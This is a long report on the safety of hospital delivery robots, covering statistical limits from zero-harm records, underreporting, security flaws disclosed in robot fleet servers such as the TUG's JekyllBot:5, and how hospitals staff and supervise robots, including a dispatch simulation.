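Zero events in 72 patients does not mean zero risk. Suppose the robot harms each patient with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that one patient escapes harm is 1 − p, and the chance that all n patients do is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest risk that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

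(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is about 3. If no harm occurs in n independent exposures, the 95% upper limit on the risk is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

All 72 patients in the iodine trial had a turn with the robot, so the upper limit on the risk of harm is 3/72, or 4.2% (the exact equation gives 4.1%). The true risk is probably far lower, but the trial alone cannot rule out harm to one patient in 24, a rate no hospital would accept for a temperature reading. The researchers chose the sample size to test whether the robot's measurements worked, and 72 patients may well be enough for that.

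The limit also holds only if the researchers were right that the robot caused none of the 13 adverse events. If it caused one, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n, or 6.6%.

If a hospital's robots made 10,000 deliveries without harming anyone, the upper limit on the risk would be 3 injuries in 10,000 deliveries. Siwek and Świetlicka used records from a German university hospital with about 360 transport requests a day. If robots handled them all, they would reach 10,000 deliveries in four weeks. At the upper limit of risk, they would injure about 39 people a year. To lower the limit to one injury in 100,000 deliveries, the hospital would need 300,000 deliveries without harm, which would take more than two years.

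Researchers can easily lose such evidence, as happened in the long Vienna deployment. The team published the number of tasks, 6,866, but no count of harms. If it had checked every task and found no harm, it could have put the risk below about 1 in 2,300 per task. The injury registers, by contrast, record injuries but not the number of exposures.

The rule also assumes that exposures are independent. Ten thousand deliveries along one quiet corridor, past the same dozen nurses who have learned to keep out of the way, provide much less information than 10,000 deliveries in many buildings. After a software update, a robot's earlier record may be a poor guide to its safety. The exposures must also resemble the conditions in which the robot will be used, so tests with healthy 40-year-olds, however many, would not establish that it is safe around people with dementia.

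### When nobody reports the harm

The arithmetic above assumes that every harm is recorded, but hospitals and care homes usually count only the harms that someone wrote down. If people report only a fraction r of harms, the chance that an exposure leads to a recorded harm is r × p rather than p. With no recorded harm, the upper limit on r × p is 3/n, so the upper limit on the actual risk p is 3/(r × n).

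| Exposures with no recorded harm | Limit if people report every harm | Limit if they report half | Limit if they report one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 patients | 1 in 24 | 1 in 12 | 1 in 2.4 |
| 10,000 deliveries | 1 in 3,333 | 1 in 1,667 | 1 in 333 |
| 300,000 deliveries | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The last column probably doesn't apply to the iodine trial, where researchers were watching for adverse events, but it could easily apply to routine deliveries. If people report one harm in ten, a hospital where robots have injured ten people still has a 35% chance (0.9^10) of having no injuries on record. If nobody reports anything, r is zero and the rule sets no limit, however many deliveries the robots make.

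Some features of elder care keep r low. A resident with dementia may not remember why they fell, and a carer who finds them on the floor won't see the robot if it has already driven away. A bruise may not appear until the next day. Harm from lost contact between carers and residents is even harder to trace. If looking after a machine keeps care workers from noticing the early signs of illness that Hundt mentions, nobody will record the robot as the cause of a late diagnosis.

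Near-miss collections, in Japan or elsewhere, can include some events that injury records miss, because people may describe a close call more freely than an injury. But a robot's involvement is recorded only if someone notices it and names the robot on the form. The collections also leave out uneventful encounters, so they cannot provide n, the total number of encounters.

A care home could estimate its own reporting rate, r. The Vienna robot's software already logged where and when the bumper stopped it, and staff could add what it had touched. If the log showed 20 contacts with people in a month and staff had filed incident forms for two of them, the reporting rate for contacts would be one in ten. The rate for broken hips would probably be higher, because a resident with a broken hip goes to hospital.

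## Security audits of robot fleets

In the best-documented security audit of hospital robots, the security firm Cynerio found five flaws in the TUG's fleet server that could have let a stranger take over entire fleets. Cynerio disclosed the flaws in April 2022, and nobody has reported an attack that used them.

### Odd traffic from a lift

In December 2021, an unnamed hospital hired Cynerio to audit its cybersecurity, according to WITF's *Autonomous robots used at UPMC and other hospitals* (2022). During the audit, a researcher noticed unusual network traffic that seemed to involve the lift and door sensors. Cynerio's *JekyllBot 5 Vulnerability Report* (2022) describes how this led to the TUG fleet server, which displayed the robots' status, maps of the hospital, and pictures and video from the robots' cameras. Further investigation showed that an intruder could also control the robots.

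This hospital had not connected its robots to the internet, so an intruder would have needed access to its internal network. Cynerio then found several hospitals, in the United States and elsewhere, whose fleet servers anyone could reach online.

Cynerio warned the hospitals and reported the flaws to Aethon, the maker of the TUG, through the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Aethon released patches a week later, according to IT Brew's *JekyllBot5 could have allowed hackers to take over hospital robots*, but WITF reported that the fixes took a few months. Both may be right, because Aethon released several patches, one of which required new firmware and an operating system update at some hospitals. In the meantime, Aethon changed firewalls at hospitals with vulnerable robots to block public access.

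The flaws became public on 12 April 2022. CISA's official advisory, *Aethon TUG Home Base Server*, lists every version of the server software before Version 24 as affected. Hospitals may therefore have been exposed for years before Cynerio found the flaws, and none of these accounts gives the date the last hospital received the update.

### One server, many robots

A control system should check who a user is (authentication) and what that user may do (authorisation). A hotel authenticates guests at reception and then gives each one a card that opens only their own room. Without authorisation, any guest's card would open every room.

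The TUG server was less secure still, because an intruder did not need a card. CISA lists two authorisation flaws. One let an outsider create an administrator account, and the other exposed hashed passwords. A third flaw let an outsider send commands to the robots. The remaining two let an outsider plant malicious code in the web pages that staff used to manage the fleet. Cynerio traced the problem to a basic design mistake, in which the security checks ran in the user's web browser and the server accepted whatever the browser sent.

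Asher Brass, Cynerio's lead researcher on the case, told IT Brew that one server can control from a dozen to more than 100 TUGs. The server also communicates with the lifts and with staff computers. Someone who controls it can redirect the whole fleet, call lifts and open medicine drawers, whereas tampering with a single robot in a corridor gives control of that robot only. The security company Recorded Future (2026) lists centralised control among the design choices that make attackers more likely to compromise entire fleets.

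### What the 9.8 measures

CISA gave the flaw that let outsiders command the robots a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. The score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which adds a figure for how easy a flaw is to exploit to a figure for how much damage it could do:

Exploitability = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − c)(1 − i)(1 − a)]

V is higher if the attack can work over a network, C if it is simple, P if it needs no account, and U if it doesn't need a legitimate user to do anything, such as click a link. The lower-case letters represent damage to confidentiality (who can see data), integrity (who can change data or commands) and availability (whether the system keeps working).

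The TUG flaw had the highest possible value for each of these. Exploitability is therefore 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. Each kind of damage counts as 0.56, so impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.87. The total is 9.76, which the scoring system rounds up to 9.8, the maximum for a flaw whose damage stays within the system that contains it. If CISA had treated the hospital's lifts and doors as separate systems, the score would have been 10.

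The formula does not account for physical injury, the number of robots or the likelihood of an attack, so a flaw in an office printer could also score 9.8.

Official sources give different severity scores for this flaw. The CVE Program's *CVE-2022-1070* (2022), an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, gives 8.2. The US National Vulnerability Database gives 8.1, according to Aqua Security's *CVE-2022-1070* (2022).

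| Where the score appears | Difficulty of attack | Damage to confidentiality, integrity, availability | Exploitability | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's advisory | Low | High, high, high | 3.89 | 5.87 | 9.8 |
| Public catalogue | Low | Low, high, none | 3.89 | 4.22 | 8.2 |
| National database | High | High, high, high | 2.22 | 5.87 | 8.1 |

The catalogue's figure looks like a clerical error. Its description and score match the flaw that exposed scrambled passwords, though the same record also mentions taking control of robots. The national database differs from the advisory only in rating the attack as difficult. These differences could matter to a hospital that deals first with flaws scored 9 or above, which would have put this one at the top of its list if it used the advisory but further down if it used either database.

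### Possible control and actual attacks

Cynerio clearly gained access to the server and the camera images. It is less clear whether the company ever moved a robot in a hospital that had not hired it. Cynerio wrote in its report that its team "could leverage the vulnerabilities to control those robots directly" from its laboratory, and in a press release Cynerio (2022) announced the "discovery, exploitation, and disclosure" of the flaws. Yet Brass told IT Brew that he never attempted to exploit them. According to the report, the researchers did not carry out most of the actions it describes, because doing so would have been dangerous.

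Cynerio's report describes, among other things, driving a robot into a patient, but nobody demonstrated this. The outcome would depend on whether the robot's own scanner and bumper still stopped it under remote control. Cynerio found commands for changing the speed and switching off the navigation laser, which is worrying, but it did not report testing the protective stop.

Aethon's chief executive, Peter Seiff, told IT Brew that no vulnerability "was actually exploited at this site or any other". Cynerio found no evidence of an attack either. CISA reported "no known public exploits" in its advisory, which refers only to attack tools in circulation, but its April 2025 entry in the CVE Program's record also lists exploitation as "none". OECD's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Hospital Robots Expose Patient Safety and Privacy Risks* has an AI-generated classification of "hazard" rather than "incident"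 because no harm was reported, which is sensible in this case.

This is reasonable evidence against a dramatic attack, since staff would probably have noticed a fleet of carts going to the wrong floors, but much weaker evidence against spying. Brass told WITF that someone could in theory have been photographing medical information for a long time, "and we would have no way of knowing it". Seiff could rule out spying only with complete access logs from every hospital, and he does not mention any in his published statement.

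Seiff also said that the system "does not interact with any sensitive data", which is hard to reconcile with a server that held staff passwords and displayed pictures from inside hospitals. Cynerio overstated the dangers by including access to patients' medical records. The access it described was to images, maps and robot data, and photographing a chart through a robot's camera would not give an intruder access to the records system.

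The flaws were real, but the most frightening scenarios came from Cynerio, which had a commercial reason to make the flaws sound alarming. It sells security for connected hospital equipment, it gave the flaws a catchy name, and its report follows Aethon's fixes with a list of Cynerio's own services. CISA, which had nothing to sell, confirmed all five flaws and the possibility of "full control of robot functions" in its advisory, but left out the crashes and the harassment of patients. Aethon told CISA which versions were affected, although it had reason to play the flaws down.

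Extortionists can make money by disrupting hospitals, although McKeon, in *JekyllBot:5 Vulnerabilities Impact Mobile Robot Used in Healthcare*, writes that most attackers want money and have no incentive to harm patients or disrupt hospitals. *Health intel-sharing group warns industry in wake of cyberattack* (McLaughlin, 2026) reported that in November 2026 a health-sector group told its members to secure their systems after cyberattacks on cold storage, including at a French blood bank. Brass had made a similar point about TUGs four years earlier. He called them "technically not clinical", but said that disrupting them would disrupt clinical work, just as tampering with a laboratory's temperature would spoil its samples.

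### Bedside robots at a Japanese hotel

In October 2019 the travel group H.I.S. acknowledged that intruders could have gained access to 100 Tapia robots at the Henn na Hotel Maihama Tokyo Bay, according to Tokyo Reporter (2019). Tapia is a pod-shaped bedside assistant that tells guests the weather and lets them shop online, and its camera faces the bed. The hotel belongs to the same chain as the one near Nagasaki that had earlier withdrawn many of its robots.

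The security engineer Lance Vick discovered that a guest could alter the robot and then use it to watch and listen to whoever slept in the room next. Vick emailed the hotel on 6 July to ask whether it paid for such reports or had a department that handled them. The hotel consulted the robot's developer, concluded that the risk was low and assumed that Vick wanted money. Vick made the flaw public on 12 October, and four days later H.I.S. apologised for "any uneasiness caused" and said it had carried out maintenance on the robots. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bedside Robots May Have Been Used to Spy on Hotel Guests* reports that the update removed the flaw.

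Despite that headline, H.I.S. said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw, and neither account identifies a victim. A guest would be unlikely to notice an attack. But an attacker would have needed access to each room, so the flaw could not have exposed all 100 robots at once.

### Pudu's control service

A flaw in the online control service run by Pudu, which makes the BellaBot serving robot, had a far wider reach. On 12 August 2025 a researcher who uses the name BobDaHacker found that the service checked whether users had logged in, but not whether they had permission to use a particular robot. *I Hacked BellaBot and Every Robot from China's Biggest Robotics Company* (BobDaHacker, 2025) describes how the researcher could see other customers' robots, change their settings and send them anywhere. The service covered Pudu robots in restaurants, hotels and hospitals. One Japanese restaurant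 group alone planned to use 3,000 BellaBots in more than 2,000 restaurants, according to Pudu Robotics' *Revolutionizing Restaurant Service at Skylark Group with BellaBot*. That is about 30 times the size of a large TUG fleet.

The researcher BobDaHacker emailed Pudu's sales, support and technical teams, and on 21 August wrote to more than 50 employees. After hearing nothing, the researcher contacted two large restaurant operators, Skylark and Zensho. Pudu replied within 48 hours, thanked the researcher and promised a fix, which followed two days later.

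In the original post, BobDaHacker accused Pudu of ignoring the reports until its revenue was at risk, but withdrew the accusation on 3 September after a video meeting with the company. Pudu had explained that it never received the first emails, began work once it learned of the flaw "through other channels", and wrote back only when the fix was ready. The correction does not identify those channels, but they could well have been the restaurant chains. If so, contacting customers did speed up Pudu's response, even though the company had not acted in bad faith. Pudu has since set up an email address for security reports.

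Neither the post nor Red Hot Cyber's *Hackable restaurant robots could serve sushi… at the attacker's home* (2025) reports an attack or an injury. The diverted medicines and blocked dining rooms in the post are hypothetical examples from BobDaHacker. Central control also made the repair easier, because Pudu could fix one online service, whereas Aethon had to update its software hospital by hospital.

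Humanoid robots, such as those that perform for diners and shoppers, can have a similar weakness. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes how the researcher Olivier Laflamme took full control of a Unitree G1 without a password from within Bluetooth range, which in a restaurant would include the next table. The attack relied partly on an online service that gave out a robot's secret key without checking who owned the robot. Unitree fixed the service in July 2026 and released new firmware in September that reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme has not checked this.

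### Commands that staff cannot see

A nurse who meets a robot in a corridor cannot tell who sent it. If an intruder directs a TUG to the wrong floor, it will look much like a lost robot, and staff who are used to lost robots will probably send it back or call for support. They would have no reason to suspect an attack unless someone checked the server's command log. A robot secretly sending camera images to an intruder would look normal.

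People who supervise robots remotely rely on the same channel. Brass told IT Brew that an intruder could have deleted legitimate users' accounts, including the one Aethon used for remote support, and that he did not know whether the company had another means of access. Modern Robotics describes a comparable flaw in the Vision 60, a robot dog used by armed forces, that could let an attacker lock out the operator and prevent them from regaining control. Spain's cybersecurity agency reported no fix for it.

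That leaves the emergency stop on the robot itself, which helps only if nobody can undo it remotely. In a 2026 case, an attacker could re-arm a robot lawnmower after someone had pressed its emergency stop, using a remote connection that owners could not see, according to Malwarebytes' *Yarbo responds to robot flaws that could mow down their owners*. The mower's maker, Yarbo (2026), publicly accepted that the researcher's "core technical findings are accurate". Cynerio did not list overriding the emergency stop among the things an intruder could do to a TUG. A hospital can check this by pressing the button and asking the vendor to try to restart the robot remotely.

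It should also work out how to stop every robot without the server. This may only take enough people to find the robots and press their stop buttons, but the map of the robots' locations is on the server.

### Protecting the network

Besides the update to Version 24, CISA advised hospitals to take these precautions:

- Keep control systems off the internet and limit their exposure to other networks.
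- Put control networks and remote devices behind firewalls, separate from the business network.
- If remote access is necessary, use a secure method such as a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts the connection. Keep it up to date, and remember that it is only as secure as the devices connected to it.
- Assess the risks and likely effects before making these changes.
- Report suspected malicious activity to CISA, and guard against email scams.

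The US health department repeated the main points to hospitals the next day in HHS's *ICS Advisory* (2022).

Keeping the server off the internet does not stop someone who is already in the building. Brass told WITF that anyone with a laptop in a hospital lobby could have seen the camera feeds, which would be true wherever the visitors' network could reach the server. The hospital group UPMC, which uses TUGs, replied that its robots were not accessible from the internet and that it had strong controls against external attacks, but this does not address access from the lobby. Separating the networks does, although a hospital cannot isolate the server completely because it has to communicate with robots, lifts and staff computers. Cynerio claims that dividing hospital networks into smaller ones could address 90% of critical risks to connected devices. The figure is Cynerio's own and supports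 its business, but CISA gives similar advice.

Network barriers also matter because fixes may arrive late or never. Modern Robotics summarises a database of published flaws that the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched on 2 December 2026. Of 255 flaws specific to robots, 167 allowed an attack over a network without a login or any action by a user. Only 127 had a confirmed fix, though vendors may have fixed others without announcing it. The group judged that 81 could have serious physical effects. These figures cover only published flaws, so they do not show what share of the robots in use is vulnerable.

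Before signing a contract, an operator can find out how the vendor handles vulnerability reports. KEENON Robotics' *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2026), which the Chinese service-robot maker wrote to comply with Australian rules, gives an email address for reports and promises to acknowledge them within 48 hours. The company commits only to work on fixes "in a timely manner".

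## How operators supervise robots day to day

ChristianaCare in Delaware began using two Moxi robots in April 2022 and assigned a full-time human helper to each. Its 2025 account of the pilot, *Charting Nurse-led Innovation*, describes what these helpers did and how the hospital recorded problems with the robots. Other operators publish much less, but their documents show that many people support a single delivery, from the nurse who empties the drawer to a technician who may be in another state.

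### Who does what

Ward staff do most of the loading and unloading. Mercy Hospital St. Louis, which has 24 TUGs, stations a worker called a patient ambassador on the nursing floors to receive deliveries and send the robots off, HEC Media reported. At MedStar Washington Hospital Center, a TUG sends a message when it arrives so that someone will unload it. The hospital's six robots made 13,800 stops in the first half of 2019, according to AAMC, or about 76 a day. If each stop took a staff member two minutes, unloading would take about two and a half hours a day, split into dozens of short interruptions.

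*Robots wheel their way into staff support roles at hospitals* (Eisenhauer, 2023) describes a TUG robot that delivers medicine from the pharmacy at Mercy Hospital Jefferson in Missouri. The pharmacist who sends the robot can follow it from her desk, see who has opened each compartment and look through its cameras. If nobody meets the robot at a stop, it waits up to ten minutes before moving on to the next, and it returns to its base after the last one. A run can take more than an hour, and any uncollected medicine goes back to the pharmacy.

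Managers set the robots' routes, hours and loads, but hospitals divide this work differently. At UCSF's Mission Bay hospital in San Francisco, each department ran its own TUG robots. CIO's *At UCSF Medical Center, robot-aided healthcare is here* reports that housekeeping loaded and scheduled the linen robots, janitors dealt with the rubbish robots, and IT stepped in only when something was wrong. Froedtert Hospital in Milwaukee gave all five of its TUGs to one cleaning team. Supervisors there queue jobs while a team member watches for problems on a computer or tablet, according to Health Facilities Management's *Robots aid Froedtert Hospital’s EVS team*. Under UCSF's arrangement, the people who run each robot know its load, but there may be nobody in charge when a linen robot and a rubbish robot block each other at a lift.

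Some managers limit robots to a few destinations. Dartmouth Health's *Robots deployed at Dartmouth Hitchcock Medical Center will provide faster, safer delivery* describes three TUGs that carry medicines from a pharmacy on level 2 to new inpatient units on levels 3 and 4. With fewer destinations, fewer doors can malfunction and fewer wards need training. UCSF instead controlled access to its robots' medicine drawers with fingerprint locks, and recorded the prints of 3,000 employees and 500 physicians during training.

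Hospitals often don't tell the public how their robots will be supervised. Children's Health Ireland's *Automated Guided Vehicles (AGVs) will be busy workers* (2024) explains that the new children's hospital has bought twenty AGVs and that staff will push the meal trolleys the last stretch to patients' rooms. It lists improved safety among the benefits but does not say who will watch or stop the vehicles.

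### ChristianaCare's robot associates

At ChristianaCare, helpers called clinical robot associates guided the robots into and out of lifts and through manual doors. They took over by remote control when a robot stalled or went the wrong way. MultiCare's robots also needed handlers, but ChristianaCare planned for this from the start.

ChristianaCare reduced the number of associates supervising its robots as the robots improved. It had one associate per robot in 2022, two for three robots in 2023, and one for three robots in 2024, from 9 a.m. to 4 p.m. In April 2024 engineers connected the robots to the lift controls so they could ride alone, but only between 5 p.m. and 7 a.m., when the lifts were quieter. The American Hospital Association had reported that ChristianaCare bought five robots, but according to the hospital's own account, it planned for six and ended up with three.

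From 7 to 9 a.m. and from 4 to 5 p.m., no associate was on duty and the robots were not allowed to use the lifts alone. Overnight they could use the lifts alone, but there was still no associate, and ChristianaCare does not say who responded when a robot got stuck. In its logs, robots travelled faster and needed less help at night, so it was reasonable to put the associate on the day shift. But fewer people are in a hospital's corridors at night to notice a robot that needs help.

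Deliveries with an associate took about five minutes less on average, and the associates prevented the longest delays. The five-minute difference may understate their value, because by 2024 they worked only in the daytime, when corridors are crowded and trips presumably take longer.

Training took more work than the hospital expected. The hospital began with a few units of "super users", then realised that every ward had to know how to receive a robot, because the pharmacy could send one to any of them. Staff took online modules written for their roles, watched demonstrations and had coaching on the ward. Nurses still did not always know whose job it was to unload the robot, and the menu of more than 80 destinations used different names from those on the ward. Items sometimes sat in the drawer until somebody claimed them.

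The most useful part of ChristianaCare's system is its issue log, which recorded where each problem happened, who was responsible for it, what they proposed, what they did and when they resolved it. The entries were reviewed at a standing weekly meeting, along with the vendor's record of every trip, which marked each one as a success, a failure or a stall. Staff also walked the robots' routes and compared the times. They found long pauses at doorways and repeated attempts to trigger a badge reader, neither of which showed up in the vendor's digital logs, and the hospital adjusted the door timers.

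The log was designed for performance problems, and ChristianaCare lists no field for injuries or near misses. If a robot brushed against a patient, staff might have logged a navigation fault, filed a safety report in another system, or recorded nothing. The hospital presumably has a system for reporting accidents, but its account does not connect that system to the log.

The pilot's grant ended in August 2025. ChristianaCare kept two robots and began transferring them from the nursing team to the departments that use them most, with a chart showing who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. The departments had not yet agreed on all the roles when the account was published. A handover like this can weaken supervision, because the people who learned which doors close too quickly are no longer in charge of the robots.

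### A large TUG hospital and the Moscow pilot

The robot notice at UNC Hospitals has a clear red-button rule for emergencies but gives staff much less guidance on a robot that is merely stuck. Staff may move a robot only in an emergency, and the notice lists no number to call.

Stanford Hospital in California had 23 TUGs in 2020, and the children's hospital next door had five more. *Robots assist Stanford Hospital's environmental services team* (Health Facilities Management, 2020) reports that managers and staff can track each robot remotely, and that the robots stop as soon as someone touches them and pull to the side of the hallway when a fire alarm sounds. At UNC, staff have to make sure the robots are out of the way during a fire alarm. Two hospitals with the same make of robot can therefore give their staff different duties in a fire, which could confuse a nurse who moves from one to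 the other.

Two Moscow hospitals have each run three robots since March 2026 in a pilot with the technology company Yandex. The robots carry samples, medicines and dressings. By early July they had travelled more than 2,000 km, moved more than two tonnes and freed almost 3,000 hours of staff time, according to the city's deputy mayor, quoted in *В стационарах используют роботов на всех этапах оказания медпомощи* (Проценко, 2026). The figure for hours looks too high, because a person walking at 4.5 km/h would cover 2,000 km in about 450 hours. The other 2,500 or so would have to come from time saved on waiting, handovers or something else, and the article does not give the calculation.

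The project's head, Sergei Runov, said the organisers had chosen the routes and loading points, trained the staff and arranged permanent technical support. They were also collecting feedback and simplifying staff login, according to Moscow City News Agency's *Роботы-доставщики помогают московским врачам уделять больше времени пациентам* (2026). Runov did not say whether Yandex or the hospitals provide the support.

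| Operator | Fleet | Training | Who may stop a robot | Who answers a stuck robot | How incidents are logged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChristianaCare | 3, later 2 | Online modules, demonstrations, coaching | Not stated; associates had remote controls | Associates by day; not stated for nights | Issue log with weekly review; no field listed for injuries |
| UNC Hospitals | 18 planned | Written notice; nothing else stated | Any staff member, in an emergency | Not stated | Not stated |
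| Stanford Hospital | 23 | Not stated | Anyone, by touching it | Not stated | Not stated |
| Moscow pilot | 6 in two hospitals | Yes; content not stated | Not stated | "Permanent technical support"; provider not stated | Not stated |

"Not stated" means that the documents don't cover the matter, though the hospital may well have an internal rule. Most of the cells marked this way concern stopping robots and recording incidents, while the documents give many figures for distances, deliveries and hours saved. A hospital could not tell from these documents which arrangement is safest.

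### Help from a distance

Vendors do some of the supervision. In *It's more than a delivery robot*, Aethon promises a command centre that monitors its TUG robots around the clock and steps in when necessary. Aethon also maps the building, loads software updates automatically and, under a maintenance plan, sends local technicians for repairs.

The case for such a centre is strong because someone there is on duty at three in the morning, has probably seen the same fault at other hospitals and does not have to leave a patient to deal with it. Tony Melanson, then Aethon's vice president of marketing, said that technicians resolved more than 97% of alerts remotely. Yardi's *Medical Robots* reports that for the rest, the centre asked a hospital employee to move the robot or whatever was blocking it. At that rate, if a hospital had 18 robots that each raised five alerts a day, the centre would reduce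 the number staff had to deal with from 90 a day to about three.

But 97% is an old figure from the company that sells the service, and it counts alerts without accounting for how much time they took or how serious they were. The remaining 3% could include the worst cases, since someone on site has to move a bed that blocks a corridor or a robot that blocks a fire exit. The figure also leaves out problems that produced no alert. If a robot traps a nurse in the corner of a lift, its software may record only an obstacle.

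Remote staff can free a robot, reroute it or keep it parked after a collision, but they can seldom prevent the collision. If a technician needs two seconds to notice a hazard and send a stop command, a robot moving at 0.8 m/s travels 1.6 m before it begins to brake. With the 0.3-second delay assumed earlier, the robot's own sensors would have stopped it within 0.56 m.

Outdoor delivery companies combine remote and local help. Under Kiwibot's *Emergency Response Plan* (2022), written for its robots at Stevenson University in Maryland, remote staff watch the robots throughout their operation. They alert field workers on campus, who are to arrive within three minutes and can stop the robot or pick it up for repair. That is quick enough for a robot stuck on a kerb, but slow if someone's foot is trapped under a wheel. In a hospital, the nearest nurse would usually get there first, so nurses need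 to know where the stop button is.

Repairs are harder still for hospitals far from a technician. Beth Ripley, an innovation leader at the Veterans Health Administration, the US health service for former soldiers, said in November 2026 that robots can sit idle in rural hospitals because "there's no one to come and fix them." Health Data Management's *VA innovation chief says rural hospitals need robots their own staff can maintain* (2026) reports that Ripley wants developers to design robots that can be maintained by the biomedical engineers who already look after a hospital's scanners. Someone in the building also has to be competent to decide whether a faulty robot should keep running, because a half-working robot is more dangerous than an idle one, which is a hazard only if it is in the way.

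Remote support also fails when the network goes down or an intruder locks out the support centre, so even a hospital with the best remote service needs a local plan.

### Counting the staff time in a delivery

Loading a robot takes about a minute. In a November 2026 simulation, Siwek and Świetlicka counted this time to test whether robots still helped when the same busy staff had to look after them.

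The researchers used 33,079 real transport requests published by the University Medical Center in Freiburg, Germany. The requests covered 92 days and included the time, origin and destination of each transport. The records do not show the contents, so the researchers assigned them at random: 40% specimens, 30% medicines, 20% supplies and 10% instruments. They also invented the deadlines, such as 25 minutes for a specimen and two hours for supplies.

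The virtual hospital had two robots and 62 human transporters over three shifts. People walked at 72 metres a minute and robots drove at 54. For each robot mission, a worker had to walk to the robot and load it, and the same worker or another had to meet it at the other end. Staff also had to clean the robot after it carried specimens or instruments. The table shows the staff time for one specimen.

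| Task | Staff minutes assumed |
|---|---|
| Loading | 1.0 |
| Coordinating with the robot | about 2 |
| Receiving | 0.8 |
| Cleaning | 2.0 |
| Total before walking and faults | about 5.8 |

In the simulation, each mission has a 2% chance of a fault and recovery takes 12 minutes on average, so faults add only about a quarter of a minute per mission. Walking adds more time, raising the total to 7.8 minutes if workers walk 72 m to load the robot and another 72 m to receive it.

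Staff spend 1.8 minutes loading the specimen and handing it over, whether they or a robot carry it. The robot saves them the time spent carrying but adds about four minutes of coordination and cleaning, plus any extra walking to meet it. It therefore saves staff time only if carrying the specimen would take more than four minutes, which at 72 metres a minute means a route of at least 288 m without lifts. For a nurse who also has to walk back to the ward, the times would be equal at half that distance.

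All these service times are assumptions, as nobody timed workers in Freiburg loading or cleaning robots. The result is sensitive to them. If coordination took half a minute instead of two minutes, the break-even route would shrink to 180 m.

The real figure can also be higher. ChristianaCare's robots made 48,600 deliveries in about 41 months, or about 39 a day. If one associate worked seven hours every day, the hospital paid for about 11 minutes of that person's time per delivery, in addition to the time ward staff spent loading and unloading. This estimate is rough, because the volume in 2024 may have differed from the average and associates did other things between rescues, but it suggests that the simulation's allowance for trouble is not excessive. Henry Ford Hospital told AAMC that it had to hire more people to run its disinfecting robots.

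### When the robots call for help

The simulation compared several rules for deciding which requests go to a robot. Each time a request arrives, the support-aware rule predicts how late the waiting deliveries would be if a person took the new request and if a robot did, including the time workers would spend on the robot. It then chooses the option with less delay. Random admission assigns requests to robots at random, at a rate set so that robots make about as many trips as under the support-aware rule. Comparing the two shows whether the support-aware rule chooses robot trips well or only limits their number.

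Siwek and Świetlicka later added a third rule, which they call an availability gate. It follows the support-aware rule but blocks the robot unless one idle worker can load it and another can receive it.

To score the rules, the researchers gave each delivery four points for every minute past its deadline if it was a specimen and one point per minute if it was anything else, then averaged the points over all requests. A specimen that arrives five minutes late scores 20, and one that arrives on time scores zero.

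| Rule | Robot missions a day | Calls to staff a day | Missions begun with no idle transporter | Staff minutes saved a day | Lateness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People carry everything | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0.968 |
| Random admission | 2.7 | 6.7 | 18% | 14.2 | 1.121 |
| Support-aware rule | 2.6 | 6.5 | 46% | 11.9 | 1.081 |
| Availability gate | 1.4 | 3.6 | 21% | 6.5 | 0.994 |

In the versions of the simulation where transporters do at least some of the work for the robots, every transporter was busy 46% of the time when the support-aware rule sent a robot, compared with 18% when a lottery did. The support-aware rule sends a robot when that would shorten the queue, which is mostly when the queue is long. But a long queue means that the transporters are busy, and the robot needs them at one or both ends of its trip. A lottery doesn't favor long queues. Halving the share of urgent specimens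 barely changed the figures, to 48% and 20%.

The gate nearly halved the calls to staff and cut the lateness score by 8%, mainly by using the robots less. Each mission still needed about two and a half calls, and the staff time saved also fell by nearly half. The gate did not bring the 21% down to zero because it relied on reports of where workers were, which were ten minutes old in half of the runs.

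Human transport without robots still did best, though only slightly better than the support-aware rule. Its advantage came entirely from runs in which transporters were unavailable 80% of the time. When they were free more than half the time, there was no detectable difference. The two robots did very little work in every case. Under the support-aware rule they handled 0.74% of requests, which would hardly justify their cost.

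In the version where transporters did all the supporting, the support-aware rule freed 4.7 minutes a day on paper, but the transporters missed just as many of their other duties as before. Saving time in quiet periods does not make up for calls that come when staff are busy. This is another reason a hospital's figures can show hours saved while its nurses feel no relief.

*A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots*, an earlier simulation by the same two researchers, used the Freiburg requests with a much smaller workforce and reached a similar result. Two robots raised the share of late or unfinished requests by 0.37 percentage points. They took up 56.4 minutes of staff time a day per 100 beds and reduced transporters' idle time in stretches of ten minutes or more by 11.5 minutes. The results can depend heavily on a single assumption. In one scenario without robots, increasing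 the number of lifts from two to four cut late deliveries from 55% to 3%. A hospital should therefore use its own figures for lifts, staffing and handling times in such a model before relying on the results.

The simulated workers also answer every call, whereas a real nurse may ignore a chiming robot because a patient needs her. Real emergencies pull several people away at once. Ignored calls and emergencies would probably make the robots wait longer than the simulation predicts.

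In the simulation, letting robots leave their loads in a receptacle at the destination, with nobody there to receive them, cut the gap between the support-aware rule and human transport by about half. Siwek and Świetlicka recommend that hospitals invest in such receptacles before buying more robots. However, this would reduce supervision, because the person who receives a delivery is often the only one who looks at the robot at the destination.

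### When somebody is really in charge

To supervise a robot, a person needs time to attend to it, a view of what it is doing, the authority to interrupt it and a control that stops it. Many arrangements that look like supervision lack at least one of these.

Hospitals can easily overestimate how much time staff have to supervise robots. Scripps says that staff with iPads always monitor the ten TUGs at Scripps Memorial Hospital La Jolla, but it does not say how many people do this or what other duties they have. Even someone with no other duties can fall behind. Suppose one person looks after three robots, and each needs help for ten minutes in every hour, at random times. About 7% of the time, two or more will need help at once, and at least one will have to wait. If each needs twenty minutes, that rises to 26%. These figures are illustrative, but a hospital could calculate its own from a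 few weeks of logs before deciding how many robots one person can handle.

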